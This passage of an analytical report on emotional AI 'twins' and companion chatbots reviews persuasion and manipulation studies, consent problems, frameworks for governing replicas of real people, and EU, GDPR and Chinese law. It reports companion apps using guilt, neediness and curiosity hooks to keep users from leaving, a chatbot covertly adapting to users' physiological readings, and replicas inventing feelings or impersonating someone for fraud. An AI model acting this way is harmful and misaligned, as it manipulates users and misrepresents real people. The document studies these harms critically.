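The experiment closest to an emotional model is also the smallest. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person held four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the readings and was told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning it. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings (53%) and 12 of 46 without them (26%).

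This is a big difference, but it doesn't show that the chatbot understood anyone's feelings. In the other conversations the chatbot had neither the readings nor the instruction to adapt, so either could have contributed to the difference. With the readings, it also asked fewer questions and made more statements. Wei and colleagues regard heart rate and pupil size as ambiguous signs of emotion. A stricter test would give the chatbot another person's readings. If it persuaded people just as well, its success wouldn't have depended on accurate readings of the person it was talking to.

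Halfway through, the researchers told the participants about the sensing. Participants then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, and access to the readings raised those ratings by much less than before. The study found no clear evidence that the effect on their opinions also shrank, but with 24 people, a real change could easily have gone unnoticed. The drop in ratings may also have had other causes, because these conversations came later in the study.

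The evidence that personalisation makes an AI only slightly more persuasive is much stronger than the evidence that it makes a large difference. This counts against the idea that a detailed profile lets an AI talk anyone into anything, but it applies less clearly to a shadow twin. The personalised models in the 2025 experiments were given a person's opinion, a short explanation of it and at most nine facts about the person, whereas Nadia has six years of Tom's messages. Facts about tax or immigration may also persuade most people in much the same way, while Tom's decision about seeing Nadia again depends on him in particular. No published experiment appears to have used a twin of a real person to influence a private decision of this kind, so the danger of an accurate emotional model is plausible but has not been measured.

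### Companion apps that make it hard to say goodbye

Some manipulation needs no knowledge of the person, as *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) shows. The study examined how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving.

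Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, fear of missing out or another emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. None of the replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, used these tactics. This suggests that a companion app can operate without them. The audit can't show whether the other companies intended their apps to reply this way.

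The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and sent a farewell. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and said how they would feel about the company. The table shows how much people kept talking, on average, and how readers reacted to the company.

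| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds | Reaction to the company, compared with a neutral reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | – |
| Says that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | Mostly no worse |
| Says that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | Worse |
| Presses the user for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | Worse on two of four measures |
| Acts out holding the user back | 1.59 | 63 | Worse |
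| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | No worse |

The hint was the most effective reply, and it drew no more complaints than a plain goodbye. People stayed because they were curious, though some wrote back to the more forceful replies because they were angry. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra messages. Many people answered politely while repeating that they had to go, and one reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". In a further experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

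The participants had short chats with an invented character, and De Freitas and colleagues expected guilt to play little part because guilt usually needs an established relationship. A twin of a man's mother would have that relationship with him from the start. If it asks "You're leaving already?", he may feel much guiltier than the participants did.

He may also be unable to tell whether the app is manipulating him, because his mother may have said this at the end of every call. The provider could then defend the reply as faithful to her. One way to check is to compare how often the twin says it with how often she did. If she complained about one goodbye in ten and her twin complains about half of them, faithful imitation doesn't explain the difference.

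### People modelled from shared messages

A conversation belongs in some sense to both of the people who had it. When Tom wrote to Nadia, he accepted that she would read his messages, remember them and perhaps show some to her sister, but that doesn't mean he agreed to let software learn from them how to talk like him. The messages also mention other people. If Tom once told Nadia about his brother's drinking, the twin may bring it up, even though the brother never wrote to her.

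Removing Tom's half of the conversation would not fully protect him, because an LLM can infer a good deal about what hurts him from Nadia's own messages, such as "I'm sorry I said that about your job". Getting everyone's consent is also hard. A family group chat might need consent from twenty people. A couple's messages would need it from only one other person, but Nadia has obvious reasons not to ask Tom.

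At work, it matters who is modelling whom. NDTV's *Why Are People In China Creating AI Clones Of Their Ex-Partners?* reports that some employees gave the colleague software information about meetings or their bosses to understand their workplace better. A worker who asks a model of her manager when to request leave is doing roughly what workers have always done by asking colleagues for advice. If the manager models her to find out how small a pay rise she would accept, he can act on the answer in ways she can't, and he can model everyone else in the department for the same purpose.

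Relatives may have better reasons. A daughter might build a twin of her father from his messages to practise telling him he should stop driving. This could spare him a clumsy conversation, but it could also turn into a search for the argument he can't resist. He might have preferred a clumsy conversation to a rehearsed one.

### Whether a secret, private replica harms anyone

It is hard to say what Tom has lost if Nadia keeps his twin on her own computer, shows it to nobody and never contacts him, and he never finds out.

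The best defence of Nadia is that using the twin is like imagining a conversation with Tom or writing one in her diary, only with better dialogue. People imagine such conversations all the time. She can lie awake thinking of what Tom would say, or write it down using his favourite phrases and give him an apology he never made. Hardly anyone would say that she needs his permission. Her memories of Tom are part of her life as well as his, and a rule that required his permission would reach uncomfortably far into her private thoughts.

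The comparison weakens once other people are involved. If the twin runs on a company's servers, Tom's messages have gone to a third party. Someone who steals the twin can ask it new questions about Tom, while a stolen diary would reveal only what Nadia had written. And if Nadia uses the twin to test twenty versions of a message to Tom, the testing affects him even if he never learns why the message worked so well.

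The twin also differs from imagination when nobody else is involved. Nadia supplies the words in her diary herself, as in the empty-chair exercise, but she may take the twin's words as evidence about Tom. If the twin generates a cruel remark, she may think worse of the real Tom and tell their friends. He would then lose some of their goodwill over something he never said, and he couldn't trace the harm to its source.

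In the remaining case, the twin stays private and doesn't change how Nadia treats Tom. If only experiences and their consequences can harm people, Tom hasn't suffered any harm. But many people would feel wronged to learn that someone had secretly read their letters for years, even if nothing had come of it, and they would think the wrong happened before they found out. Tom could object to the twin on similar grounds, because he ended the relationship partly to stop being intimate with Nadia, and the twin gives her that closeness in his manner. According to Gamereactor, one of the scenarios listed for the ex-partner software is "late night emo".

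The Croatian outlet 24sata's *Fali vam bivši/a?*, an article written partly with AI, mentions a comparison of such twins with revenge pornography, in which someone uses material made in confidence in a way the other person would never accept. The breach of confidence is similar, but revenge pornography does much of its damage because other people see it, and nobody sees Nadia's twin. Keeping a former partner's intimate letters after the partner has asked for them back seems a closer comparison.

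The diary argument therefore seems strong for a replica that a user keeps on her own device and treats as fiction. It does little to justify a provider storing the messages or selling access to the replica. Most users can't easily build a private replica, and even those who do may struggle to keep treating its replies as fiction.

### When a replica impersonates someone

A replica is no longer a private matter once someone uses it to impersonate the person it represents. Suppose Maya's father receives messages that sound exactly like her and say she is in serious trouble, so he sends his savings. To deceive him, the replica only has to sound like Maya for a few minutes while he is frightened for her, which it can do without modeling her mind well.

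Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list scams among the likely uses of persuasive AI. They note that the persuaders they studied were strangers, and that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. An impersonator exploits such a relationship. Personal data may therefore be more dangerous when it helps a system impersonate someone the target trusts than when it helps the system choose an argument, although researchers could hardly test this with people's real savings at stake.

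Besides losing money, Maya's father may be ashamed to tell anyone, and he may hesitate the next time she actually needs help. Someone who wanted to isolate Maya could do similar damage without stealing anything, by sending her friends cold or insulting messages in her style. Maya would then have to persuade them that she hadn't written the messages. It is hard to know how often twins of specific people are used this way, because victims may never find out whether a person or a program wrote the messages. Maya may have no sign that anyone has made a twin of her until her father calls about the money.

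## Rules and standards proposed for human digital twins

Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have written proposals for human digital twins, mainly for people and companies that want to use twins responsibly and for regulators who might turn some of the proposals into rules. A fraudster who impersonates a daughter to rob her father will ignore any code of ethics. Most of the proposals are recent, and hardly any have been tried on a working twin.

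### A minimum test for permissible twins

In 2024 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed a "minimally viable permissibility principle" for digital duplicates, their term for partial copies of real people that can act at least partly on their own. They wanted a test that people with very different moral views could accept. Under the principle, a duplicate is permissible if it meets five conditions.

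The first condition is informed consent. The person must know who is copying them and why, and should be able to try the duplicate and veto it before anyone else uses it. They can withdraw consent at any time, and a new use requires new consent. Nadia's twin of Tom fails this condition. Danaher and Nyholm consider a similar case, in which someone privately copies their boss to let off steam, much as they might throw darts at the boss's picture. They aren't persuaded that this is acceptable, because a private copy is hard to keep private and takes far more personal data than a picture.

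The duplicate must also have some positive value that other people could recognise. Amusing a lonely owner is enough, but a fraudster's profit doesn't count. Under the transparency condition, anyone who deals with the duplicate must know that it is a duplicate. Danaher and Nyholm would rather remind people too often than too rarely, at least until everyone has learned where to expect duplicates.

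The fourth condition, which they expect to be the hardest to meet, is that someone must take appropriate steps to reduce the risks. By default, this responsibility falls to whoever has the most control over the duplicate's effects. But duplicates are digital files, which are easy to copy and share, so even a careful creator can lose control of them.

Finally, nobody should use a duplicate where the real person ought to be present. A husband who sends his duplicate to hear about his wife's day fails this condition even if the duplicate listens well, because part of what she wants is his attention. Danaher and Nyholm accept that expectations about presence vary. For example, paying strangers to mourn at a funeral seems disrespectful in some cultures and respectful in others.

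Danaher and Nyholm claim only that meeting all five conditions is enough to make a duplicate permissible, so a duplicate that meets them could still be a bad idea, and one that fails a condition isn't necessarily wrong. They allow for exceptions, especially for the dead. If someone died without consenting, they suggest waiting for a period comparable to copyright, which often lasts about 70 years after death, though research on a public figure might justify starting earlier. A wait that long would rule out almost every griefbot a grieving relative might want, unless the dead person had agreed to it.

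Miyahara and Shimizu raised a different objection in 2025. According to *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* (Fenwick and Jurcys, 2025), they argue that the principle overlooks "functional scarcity", the value that a rare talent loses once people can clone it. Suppose a gifted grief counsellor licenses her twin to a hospital. She consents, patients benefit and everyone knows that they are talking to a twin, so the twin satisfies the principle. After 500 such licences, her own time may be worth much less and newly trained counsellors may struggle to find work, although no single licence caused this. Danaher and Nyholm do list a loss in the value of individuality among the possible harms, but they doubt that anyone could be required to prevent such a diffuse harm. The objection is probably stronger for counsellors and singers than for parents, because children seldom love their parents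 for a rare skill.

The principle also gives nobody the power to enforce it. Fenwick and Jurcys would add three legal principles. Individuals, not companies, would be the main stewards of their data. Systems would keep that data inaccessible unless the person chose to share it, for example by processing it on the person's own device. People would have "dominion" over their twins, including the right to exclude others and to profit from the twins' use. Jurcys co-founded a company that sells personal-data technology, so he has a commercial interest in this approach.

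Bonagiri and colleagues think the represented person should have enforceable rights over what happens to the twin, but that no one should own it. This seems more workable than ownership for twins built from relationships. Tom's twin, for example, is based on messages that he and Nadia both wrote and that mention his brother, so it is hard to say who would own it.

Hurshman and colleagues offer a more flexible framework, based on harm and proportionality. It rests on four values whose relative weight can differ between, say, medicine and entertainment: permission to use the information, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. The paper came out of an experts' meeting in Singapore in September 2025, according to an earlier version, *Beyond Deepfakes* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2025). Nyholm is one of the authors. Varying the weights makes sense, since authenticity matters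 more in a memorial than in a comedy sketch, but it also means that two reasonable people can apply the framework to the same griefbot and disagree.

### Measuring a twin's power

These tests are all for deciding whether a twin should exist. The 5A framework from Bonagiri and colleagues, which has five parts, is more useful for working out how closely to supervise one.

Authority is what the twin may do on someone's behalf. A twin with little authority can only make suggestions, one with more can book an appointment, and one with the most can spend money or commit the person to a decision. Autonomy is how much the twin does without being asked. The strongest proxies have high levels of both, but a twin can have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, a twin that constantly volunteers advice but can't send a message has high autonomy and low authority, while one that has full access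 to a bank account but waits for instructions has the reverse.

Access and control covers who can inspect, correct, suspend or shut down the twin, and who can see its output. Accountability covers who is responsible for harm and whether anyone can trace how it happened. Availability includes access to useful twins, such as a memory aid for someone with dementia, and the freedom to refuse one without losing a job or medical care. It would also limit how many powerful twins a company could deploy to negotiate with people who have none.

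A digital twin can have a lot of influence over a person's treatment even if it has little authority to act by itself. Diego's twin can't send a message or change a prescription, but his care team at the clinic acts on its predictions. A rule that covered only what software does by itself would not cover his twin.

### Ten requirements for high-risk twins

For twins that they consider high-risk, Bonagiri and colleagues propose ten requirements, which are meant to work together.

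| Requirement | What it would mean in practice |
|---|---|
| Layered consent | Ask separately about each kind of use |
| Purpose binding | Restrict and log access so that nobody can quietly reuse the twin |
| Validity testing | Check that the model measures what it claims to, for different groups and over time |
| Audit logs | Record the data, model version, permissions and approvals behind each use |
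| Proxy-action labels | Mark messages and decisions that the twin produced or shaped |
| Contestation | Give people a way to dispute what the twin infers or does |
| Revocation and retirement | Let people pause, narrow, export or shut down the twin |
| Independent review | Have outsiders assess institutional simulations and high-stakes actions |
| Availability and refusal | Widen access to important benefits and protect people who decline |
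| Limits on proxy power | Restrict large-scale use of powerful twins in areas such as hiring and politics |

Layered consent replaces a single "I agree" with separate permissions for collecting data, modelling the person, simulating their reactions, intervening, acting in their name, sharing with others and any later use. Maya could let her twin draft messages but not send them, and read her work documents but not her private ones. Diego could accept simulations that support his treatment and refuse to let an insurer see them. However, people already accept software terms without reading them, and they could do the same with seven permissions that need regular renewal. A provider could reduce this risk by leaving every permission off until the person first needs it.

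Several of the requirements involve claim discipline, which means that a provider may claim only what its evidence supports. Predicting Diego's missed appointments, for example, doesn't show that a system can identify his motivation. Each provider would publish a "system card" listing the mental traits it claims the twin models, the data and evidence behind each, the remaining uncertainty and the prohibited uses. On an honest card for Tom's twin, the provider might state that the twin imitates his writing style and that nobody has tested whether it predicts his feelings. Since no published study has tested such predictions for a named person's own relationships, most cards for emotional twins would currently need the same disclosure about feelings. This disclosure might deter some customers, which is part of its purpose.

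Contestation lets people challenge a twin without proving that the model is technically wrong. Diego could object that an inference doesn't represent him, that the clinic used the twin in a way it had no permission for, or that the model is out of date. Other people the twin affects could object too, so Tom's brother could complain about a twin that discusses his drinking. People can't contest a twin they don't know about, so Bonagiri and colleagues also want people to have a right to know when someone models or simulates them. They don't say who should settle the dispute if the clinic rejects Diego's objection.

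Model retirement means taking a twin out of use when it has become outdated, unsafe or unwanted, or no longer suits its original purpose. For a conversational twin, this would go beyond deleting an account to cover the source messages, inferred traits, summaries, any specially trained model, and backups. If a company deleted Tom's messages but kept its summary that he avoids apologising, it would still have part of the twin. Retirement can also conflict with other duties, since a clinic may have to keep medical records, including how a prediction influenced someone's care. The audit logs could become a detailed history of a person's private life, so Bonagiri and colleagues would restrict access to them.

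The threshold for "high-risk" is a bigger problem because almost every twin in this field meets it. It includes any twin that can shape someone's beliefs, emotions or choices, so it does little to distinguish a clinic's simulator from a chatbot that shares a grandmother's recipes. It also includes any twin used without meaningful consent. Nadia's home-made twin of Tom meets both descriptions, but she is unlikely to arrange an independent review. Institutions and commercial providers have staff, contracts and something to lose, so the requirements make the most sense for them.

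### Griefbots and consent from both sides

Consent usually means the consent of the person the twin models. *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), by Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, also considers the person who talks to the twin. In a University of Cambridge article on their work, Hollanek warns that realistic recreations of those they have lost could subject people to "unwanted digital hauntings". A dying father might record himself for a griefbot and leave it to a daughter who doesn't want it. His consent allows the company to use his voice, but she should still be able to refuse the messages.

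She may also accept the griefbot and later want to stop using it. The two researchers ask designers to prioritize opt-out procedures that let users end the relationship with emotional closure. A company could, for instance, offer a last conversation, a saved archive and a date after which the griefbot will send nothing more. It could also let users leave without a farewell, because a mandatory one might become another way of keeping them.

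Consent from both sides works well when a griefbot simulates a father for his only child. It helps less if he has two children and only one wants the griefbot to continue. Even if the daughter is allowed to block its messages, she may still hate knowing that her brother talks to it every night. The father is no longer alive to settle the dispute, and his earlier consent may not cover it. Providers could ask people in advance how long their griefbot should last and who may shut it down.

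### The last word on one's own feelings

Affective sovereignty is the principle that people should remain the final interpreters of their own emotions, even when a computer offers a persuasive interpretation of its own. *Interpretive Authority*, an article that presents the idea, warns that a chatbot can gradually settle how someone understands an experience without saying anything false. If Nadia wonders whether she felt sad or relieved after a breakup, and a fluent chatbot keeps calling the feeling grief, she may find it harder to consider that she felt relieved.

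The article recommends that systems present any emotional reading with its basis and uncertainty, and let users revise or decline it. Evaluators would check accuracy and also test whether repeated conversations narrow the range of interpretations a person considers.

The researchers behind the idea have also given it a computational form. They treat overriding someone's interpretation as a cost that developers can measure and reduce, separately from the cost of being wrong. A simplified, invented version shows how this might work. Ben says he is tired, but an app puts the chance that he is angry at 0.7. If the app only wants to avoid errors, it calls him angry, because it then expects to be wrong 30% of the time instead of 70%. Now add a cost, *c*, for contradicting him:

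cost of calling him angry = 0.3 + *c*

cost of accepting that he is tired = 0.7

The app accepts Ben's account if *c* is above 0.4. But if it estimates a 95% probability that he is angry, the expected penalty is 0.05 + *c* for overruling him and 0.95 for accepting his account, so *c* has to be above 0.9. A moderate value of *c* gives Ben some protection, but the app can still overrule him if its estimate is high enough. To guarantee that the app always accepts his account, developers would have to set *c* to at least 1 in this version, or forbid the override.

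The formal proposal has three measures: an Interpretive Override Score, an After-correction Misalignment Rate and a measure of Affective Divergence. It also has a machine-readable "contract" that limits what a system may do with someone's emotions. In simulations with ten random starting points, enforcing such limits cut the override score from 32.4% to 14.1%. This shows that the software can follow the rule, but not that users keep more control over how they understand themselves. The researchers had planned a study with 48 people but had not run it when they published.

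People can be wrong about their own feelings, and affective sovereignty allows a system to suggest this as long as it accepts their answer. Twins are a harder case because they also make claims about the feelings of the person they model. Nadia can reject what Tom's twin says about her emotions, but if it tells her "I never stopped loving you", only Tom could correct it, and he isn't in the conversation.

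### Vulnerable situations instead of vulnerable groups

Many safety rules either restrict emotional conversation for everyone or single out groups such as children and older people. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue against relying on either approach. Blanket restrictions take away support that helps some lonely people, and may send them to less regulated services. Lists of vulnerable groups are never complete, and the groups overlap. They describe a 78-year-old with heart failure who lives alone and is mourning a spouse, and ask which group's rules should apply. Someone who fits no category may also become highly vulnerable within months, after a divorce or a diagnosis.

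They propose looking instead at the situation, which combines the user's condition, the topic of the conversation, how the relationship is developing and how the product works. They describe five kinds of situation, which often occur together.

| Situation | What is at risk | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Health or life | In an emergency, interrupt the conversation and direct the user to help |
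| Emotional | The ability to cope with strong feelings | Acknowledge distress without feeding it, and limit repeated reassurance |
| Cognitive | Sound beliefs | Put accuracy before agreement, and separate feelings from facts |
| Autonomy | The user's own decisions | Keep alternatives visible and support the user's reasoning |
| Relational | Ties with other people | Avoid endearments and claims of unique closeness, and step in gently as attachment forms |

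The required responses come from seven principles: avoiding harm, doing good, justice, autonomy, respect, connection with other people, and extra protection for certain groups. Group membership matters only as a reason to start from a higher level of protection. Xu and colleagues make a strong exception for children, because a child can form lasting expectations about relationships even if no single conversation looks dangerous.

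The framework has four guardrails to keep the system from diagnosing people. The system should infer no more than it needs, let its assessments expire, allow users to dispute them, and prefer mild and reversible measures. However, attachment becomes apparent over months, as the framework emphasises, so a system can't detect it without keeping some record of how the user has changed. A record that describes the user as "increasingly attached" begins to resemble the lasting label that the guardrails forbid. Storing only a few facts that the user can see, such as how often they talk to the system, might be a reasonable compromise.

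Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements go beyond what current systems can reliably do. AI YOU's emotion monitor, for example, often misread everyday dialogue. The framework also does not separately account for the person a twin represents. Its ban on endearments is sensible for an invented companion, but a twin of someone's grandmother may misrepresent her if it never says "sweetheart".

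The engineering association IEEE published a broader standard in 2024, IEEE 7014, on the ethics of "emulated empathy", which covers systems that detect, respond to or simulate emotional states. A follow-up project, P7014.1, concerns general-purpose AI that acts as a partner to its user. Such standards give developers a common process and vocabulary, but following them is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A twin also emulates the empathy of one particular person, so its developers would need an additional rule about attributing feelings to that person that they have not expressed.

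### A twin of a living mother

A hypothetical example shows how these proposals would work together. Ruth, who is 71, lets a company build a twin from ten hours of recorded stories and her messages to her daughter, Clara. Clara lives nine time zones away and can ask the twin about recipes and family history while Ruth is asleep. Ruth tries the twin and approves it before Clara uses it. Clara knows she is talking to a twin, and she and Ruth still speak every Sunday. If the company keeps the data secure, the twin plausibly meets all five of Danaher and Nyholm's conditions.

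Eight months later, Clara is getting divorced and talks to the twin every night. She has stopped phoning on Sundays. One night the twin tells her that it has forgiven her for moving so far away, a subject she and Ruth have never discussed.

| What happens | Permissibility principle | Ten requirements | Proposals on feelings and relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara asks how Ruth makes plum cake | Allowed | Allowed, because Ruth agreed to this use | Allowed |
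| The twin calls her "darling", as Ruth does | Allowed | Allowed if Ruth agreed to a personal tone | Against the rule that Xu and colleagues propose for growing attachment |
| The twin forgives her for moving away | Not covered by Ruth's consent | Forbidden without evidence and permission | Ruth should have the last word, but isn't there |
| Clara talks to the twin instead of phoning | Undecided, since people disagree about when a mother should be present | Undecided | The twin should encourage her to phone |
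| Ruth withdraws her consent | Ruth may do so at any time | The twin should stop, subject to safety and other people's rights | The ending should be gentle, but no proposal sets a deadline |

Layered consent would help in cases like the twin's forgiveness of Clara. Ruth agreed to recipes and stories, so the company could have built the twin to decline questions about her feelings towards Clara and suggest asking Ruth. Clara would probably have found that frustrating at three in the morning, but without it she bases her understanding of her mother on something Ruth never said.

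The endearment is a smaller matter, but it puts fidelity in conflict with the user's safety. If the twin stops saying "darling" because Clara has become attached, it sounds less like Ruth, and Clara may feel rejected. Every message that keeps the word, though, makes it easier for her to forget that Ruth isn't there. The company could avoid a sudden change by asking both women at the start how affectionate the twin should be. It would still have to decide what to do if they asked for more warmth than seemed good for Clara.

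Ruth then reads the conversation about forgiveness, is upset, and withdraws her consent. Clara says she can't get through the night without the twin. The requirements allow a provider to limit a shutdown for reasons of safety or third-party rights, and a company could argue that Clara's dependence is such a reason. Accepting this argument would give companies an incentive to make customers more dependent, because greater dependence would strengthen the case for keeping the twin running and collecting the subscription.

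The company should therefore end the twin even though Clara depends on it, but her dependence should affect how it does so. The company could immediately stop generating new words in Ruth's name, explain why in its own name, and put Clara in touch with someone who can help. She would keep the letters and recordings Ruth had given her. If Clara seemed likely to harm herself, the company should direct her to emergency help, which it can do without using her mother's voice.

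A sudden end could still hurt Clara badly, and a two-week wind-down might do Ruth very little harm. That is a good reason to ask Ruth, but not to go ahead without her. She could agree to a final conversation or even write the goodbye herself. Clara's distress may also make it hard for Ruth to refuse, so someone other than the company should ask her, since the company profits from every extra week. Ruth can also phone Clara, which the dead can't do and most former partners can't or won't.

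Even a clear decision may be hard to carry out. If Clara has exported the twin to her own computer, the company can't retire that copy. She could also build a rougher version from her memories and her own messages to Ruth, which are hers to keep.

The proposals offer less guidance if Ruth develops dementia before she reads the conversation. Danaher and Nyholm want consent to continue over time, but Ruth might no longer be able to renew or withdraw it. They would also prevent her from using a twin of herself if she couldn't tell it was separate from her. Bonagiri and colleagues leave open how to govern twins of people who have died or lost the capacity to decide. The company could have asked Ruth at the start whether the twin should stop, stay the same or keep changing if she became ill, and whom she trusted to decide.

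### Which safeguards researchers have tested

No trial appears to have tested safeguards on twins of loved ones. The available evidence comes from ordinary chatbots and covers only a few of the measures above.

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI is the simplest safeguard, but in Cheng and colleagues' experiment it didn't make endorsement any less influential. That experiment tested only a single label on a single reply. Reminders repeated over months of conversation could make people more cautious, as the bots' mistakes did for some of the griefbot users Li and Lan studied. But Clara never forgets that the twin is software, so another reminder may tell her nothing new, and at three in the morning it might only make her feel more alone.

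Limits on use have even less evidence behind them. Babu, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional AI and the rise of pseudo-intimacy*, propose matching safeguards to risk. People with good support offline would need little intervention. Those who increasingly rely on the system in the evenings would be gently encouraged to contact other people. Those with severe social anxiety, little support and long nights of use would get session limits or a transfer to a human. The researchers haven't tested the scheme, and they describe the harms it is meant to prevent as predictions that still need long-term evidence.

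The month-long ChatGPT trial can't show whether a time limit would help, because participants largely chose how long to talk. In the UK trial, sadness at ending conversations grew even though the daily sessions were short. Attachment might therefore still form under a limit of ten minutes a day, though the trial didn't compare short sessions with long ones.

Reducing a system's warmth has the strongest experimental support, since people in the UK trial became less attached to the relationship-avoiding models. But the coldest model also left the most people feeling worse after saying goodbye, which fits Xu and colleagues' view that a colder system isn't necessarily safer. A provider might do best to make a twin somewhat less affectionate from the start, before anyone depends on its warmth.

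Changes that users don't see have also shown some promise. Bensal and colleagues reduced sycophancy by storing the assistant's side of a conversation along with the user's, although their users were simulated. This safeguard would be easy to add to a twin like Ruth's. The software would then have a record that Clara wanted forgiveness and that Ruth had never discussed it.

Researchers could test reminders and limits together by randomly assigning volunteers to different versions of a twin of a consenting relative. They could measure attachment and well-being, as in the chatbot trials, and ask the relatives how fairly the twin represented them. If the twin models a living parent, they could also count the phone calls between the volunteer and that parent.

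## What existing law covers and what it leaves out

Unlike voluntary standards, laws are binding, but few legislators had twins of specific people in mind when they wrote them. The relevant laws deal with personal data, manipulative software, companion chatbots, or copied voices and faces, so the protection they give Tom, Nadia or Diego can depend on whether the twin speaks aloud and who runs it.

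### Manipulation and emotion under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to risk. Two of its bans, in force since February 2025, concern manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The provider need not intend the distortion.

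Suppose Tom's twin invents an apology and Nadia renews her subscription. The apology is arguably deceptive, but the provider could answer that she knew she was talking to software, and a month's fee is hardly significant harm. Eight months of isolation might be significant harm, but a regulator would have to link it to the twin, and even the trials of ordinary chatbots leave it uncertain whether they cause isolation. The ban on exploiting vulnerability doesn't list grief or heartbreak, so it probably wouldn't cover a heartbroken user, though severe depression might qualify as a disability.

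The Act's limits on emotion recognition don't cover most conversational twins. Article 3 defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which is data about the body or behaviour, such as a face, a voice or a typing rhythm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines apply the same definition to the ban on inferring emotions at work and in schools, which has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The ban therefore applies to an employer who analyses Diego's voice for signs of resentment, but not to one who uses an LLM to look for resentment in his emails. Tom's twin doesn't meet the definition either, because it works from six years of text. The Digital Me could meet it if it inferred emotions from its wristband data.

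Under Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, providers must make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. This rule would help Maya's client if the twin wrote to him directly. It does little for Clara, who already knows that her mother's twin is software and needs to know which of its statements came from her mother.

The Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delays some of the Act's duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including emotion recognition, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. These duties include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, so a clinic with a twin like Diego's may have more than a year before it must meet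 them. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI-generated intimate imagery of people who haven't consented to it, which could matter for replicas of former partners.

The Act's duties for people who use AI systems don't apply to individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, so Nadia has no obligations under it, though her provider may.

### What the GDPR gives the represented person

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects anyone whose data an organisation processes, whether or not they are a customer. That makes it more useful to Tom than the AI Act. The provider needs a legal basis for using his messages, and Nadia can't consent for him. If the messages reveal information about his health or sex life, the provider usually needs his explicit consent or one of a few exceptions.

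Tom can ask the provider for a copy of his data (Article 15), have errors corrected (Article 16) and, in many cases, have the data erased (Article 17). These rights can extend to what the software has inferred about him. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data, so a stored note that Tom avoids apologising should count as his personal data too. He may not know that the note exists, but a company that obtains his data from someone else must normally tell him within a month, unless doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

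Bonagiri and colleagues doubt that these rights give people enough control over a cognitive twin. It is much harder to correct a trait spread across a trained model's internal numbers, or a reaction that the software generates only when asked, than to correct a wrong birthday. An institution may also claim that it models "workers like Maya" rather than Maya herself, then use the result to judge her. Diego might let the clinic use his records without realising that it would use them to rehearse conversations with him.

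The GDPR also has two gaps that matter for twins. One is its exemption for purely personal or household activity. If Nadia runs the twin on her own computer and shows it to nobody, as with the private replica discussed earlier, the regulation doesn't apply to her. If she publishes it in an open online gallery, she probably loses the exemption, because the court held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that putting other people's data on a public website isn't a household activity. If she uses a company's service, she may be exempt while the company isn't, because the regulation still covers those who provide the means for private processing.

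The other gap is that the GDPR doesn't protect the data of people who have died, though member states may add their own rules. Denmark extends data protection for ten years after death, and France lets people leave instructions about their data. Suppose Ruth lives in a country with no such rule. While she is alive, she can withdraw her consent and demand that the company erase her data. If she dies without doing so, her executor has no equivalent right under the GDPR. Clara and anyone else mentioned in the messages keep their rights over their own data, so data protection law almost always covers some of the data in a griefbot.

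In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority enforced the regulation against Replika, a companion app. Its developer, Luka, then removed romantic and sexual features without warning users. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) describes the grief that followed and cites a Harvard working paper on Replika's forum, where the share of posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% after the change. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million over its legal basis for processing data, its privacy notice and its lack of age checks. The case shows that data protection law can apply to an emotional product, but also that users may be hurt if a company responds abruptly.

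### China's rules on dependence

China's Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services come closer to describing the problem. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that five government agencies jointly issued the Measures, which took effect on 15 July. According to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, they cover public services that imitate a natural person's personality, thinking and communication style for continuing emotional interaction. A commercial griefbot or a hosted replica of an ex fits that description well. Work assistants without such interaction are exempt, so Maya's twin would be too.

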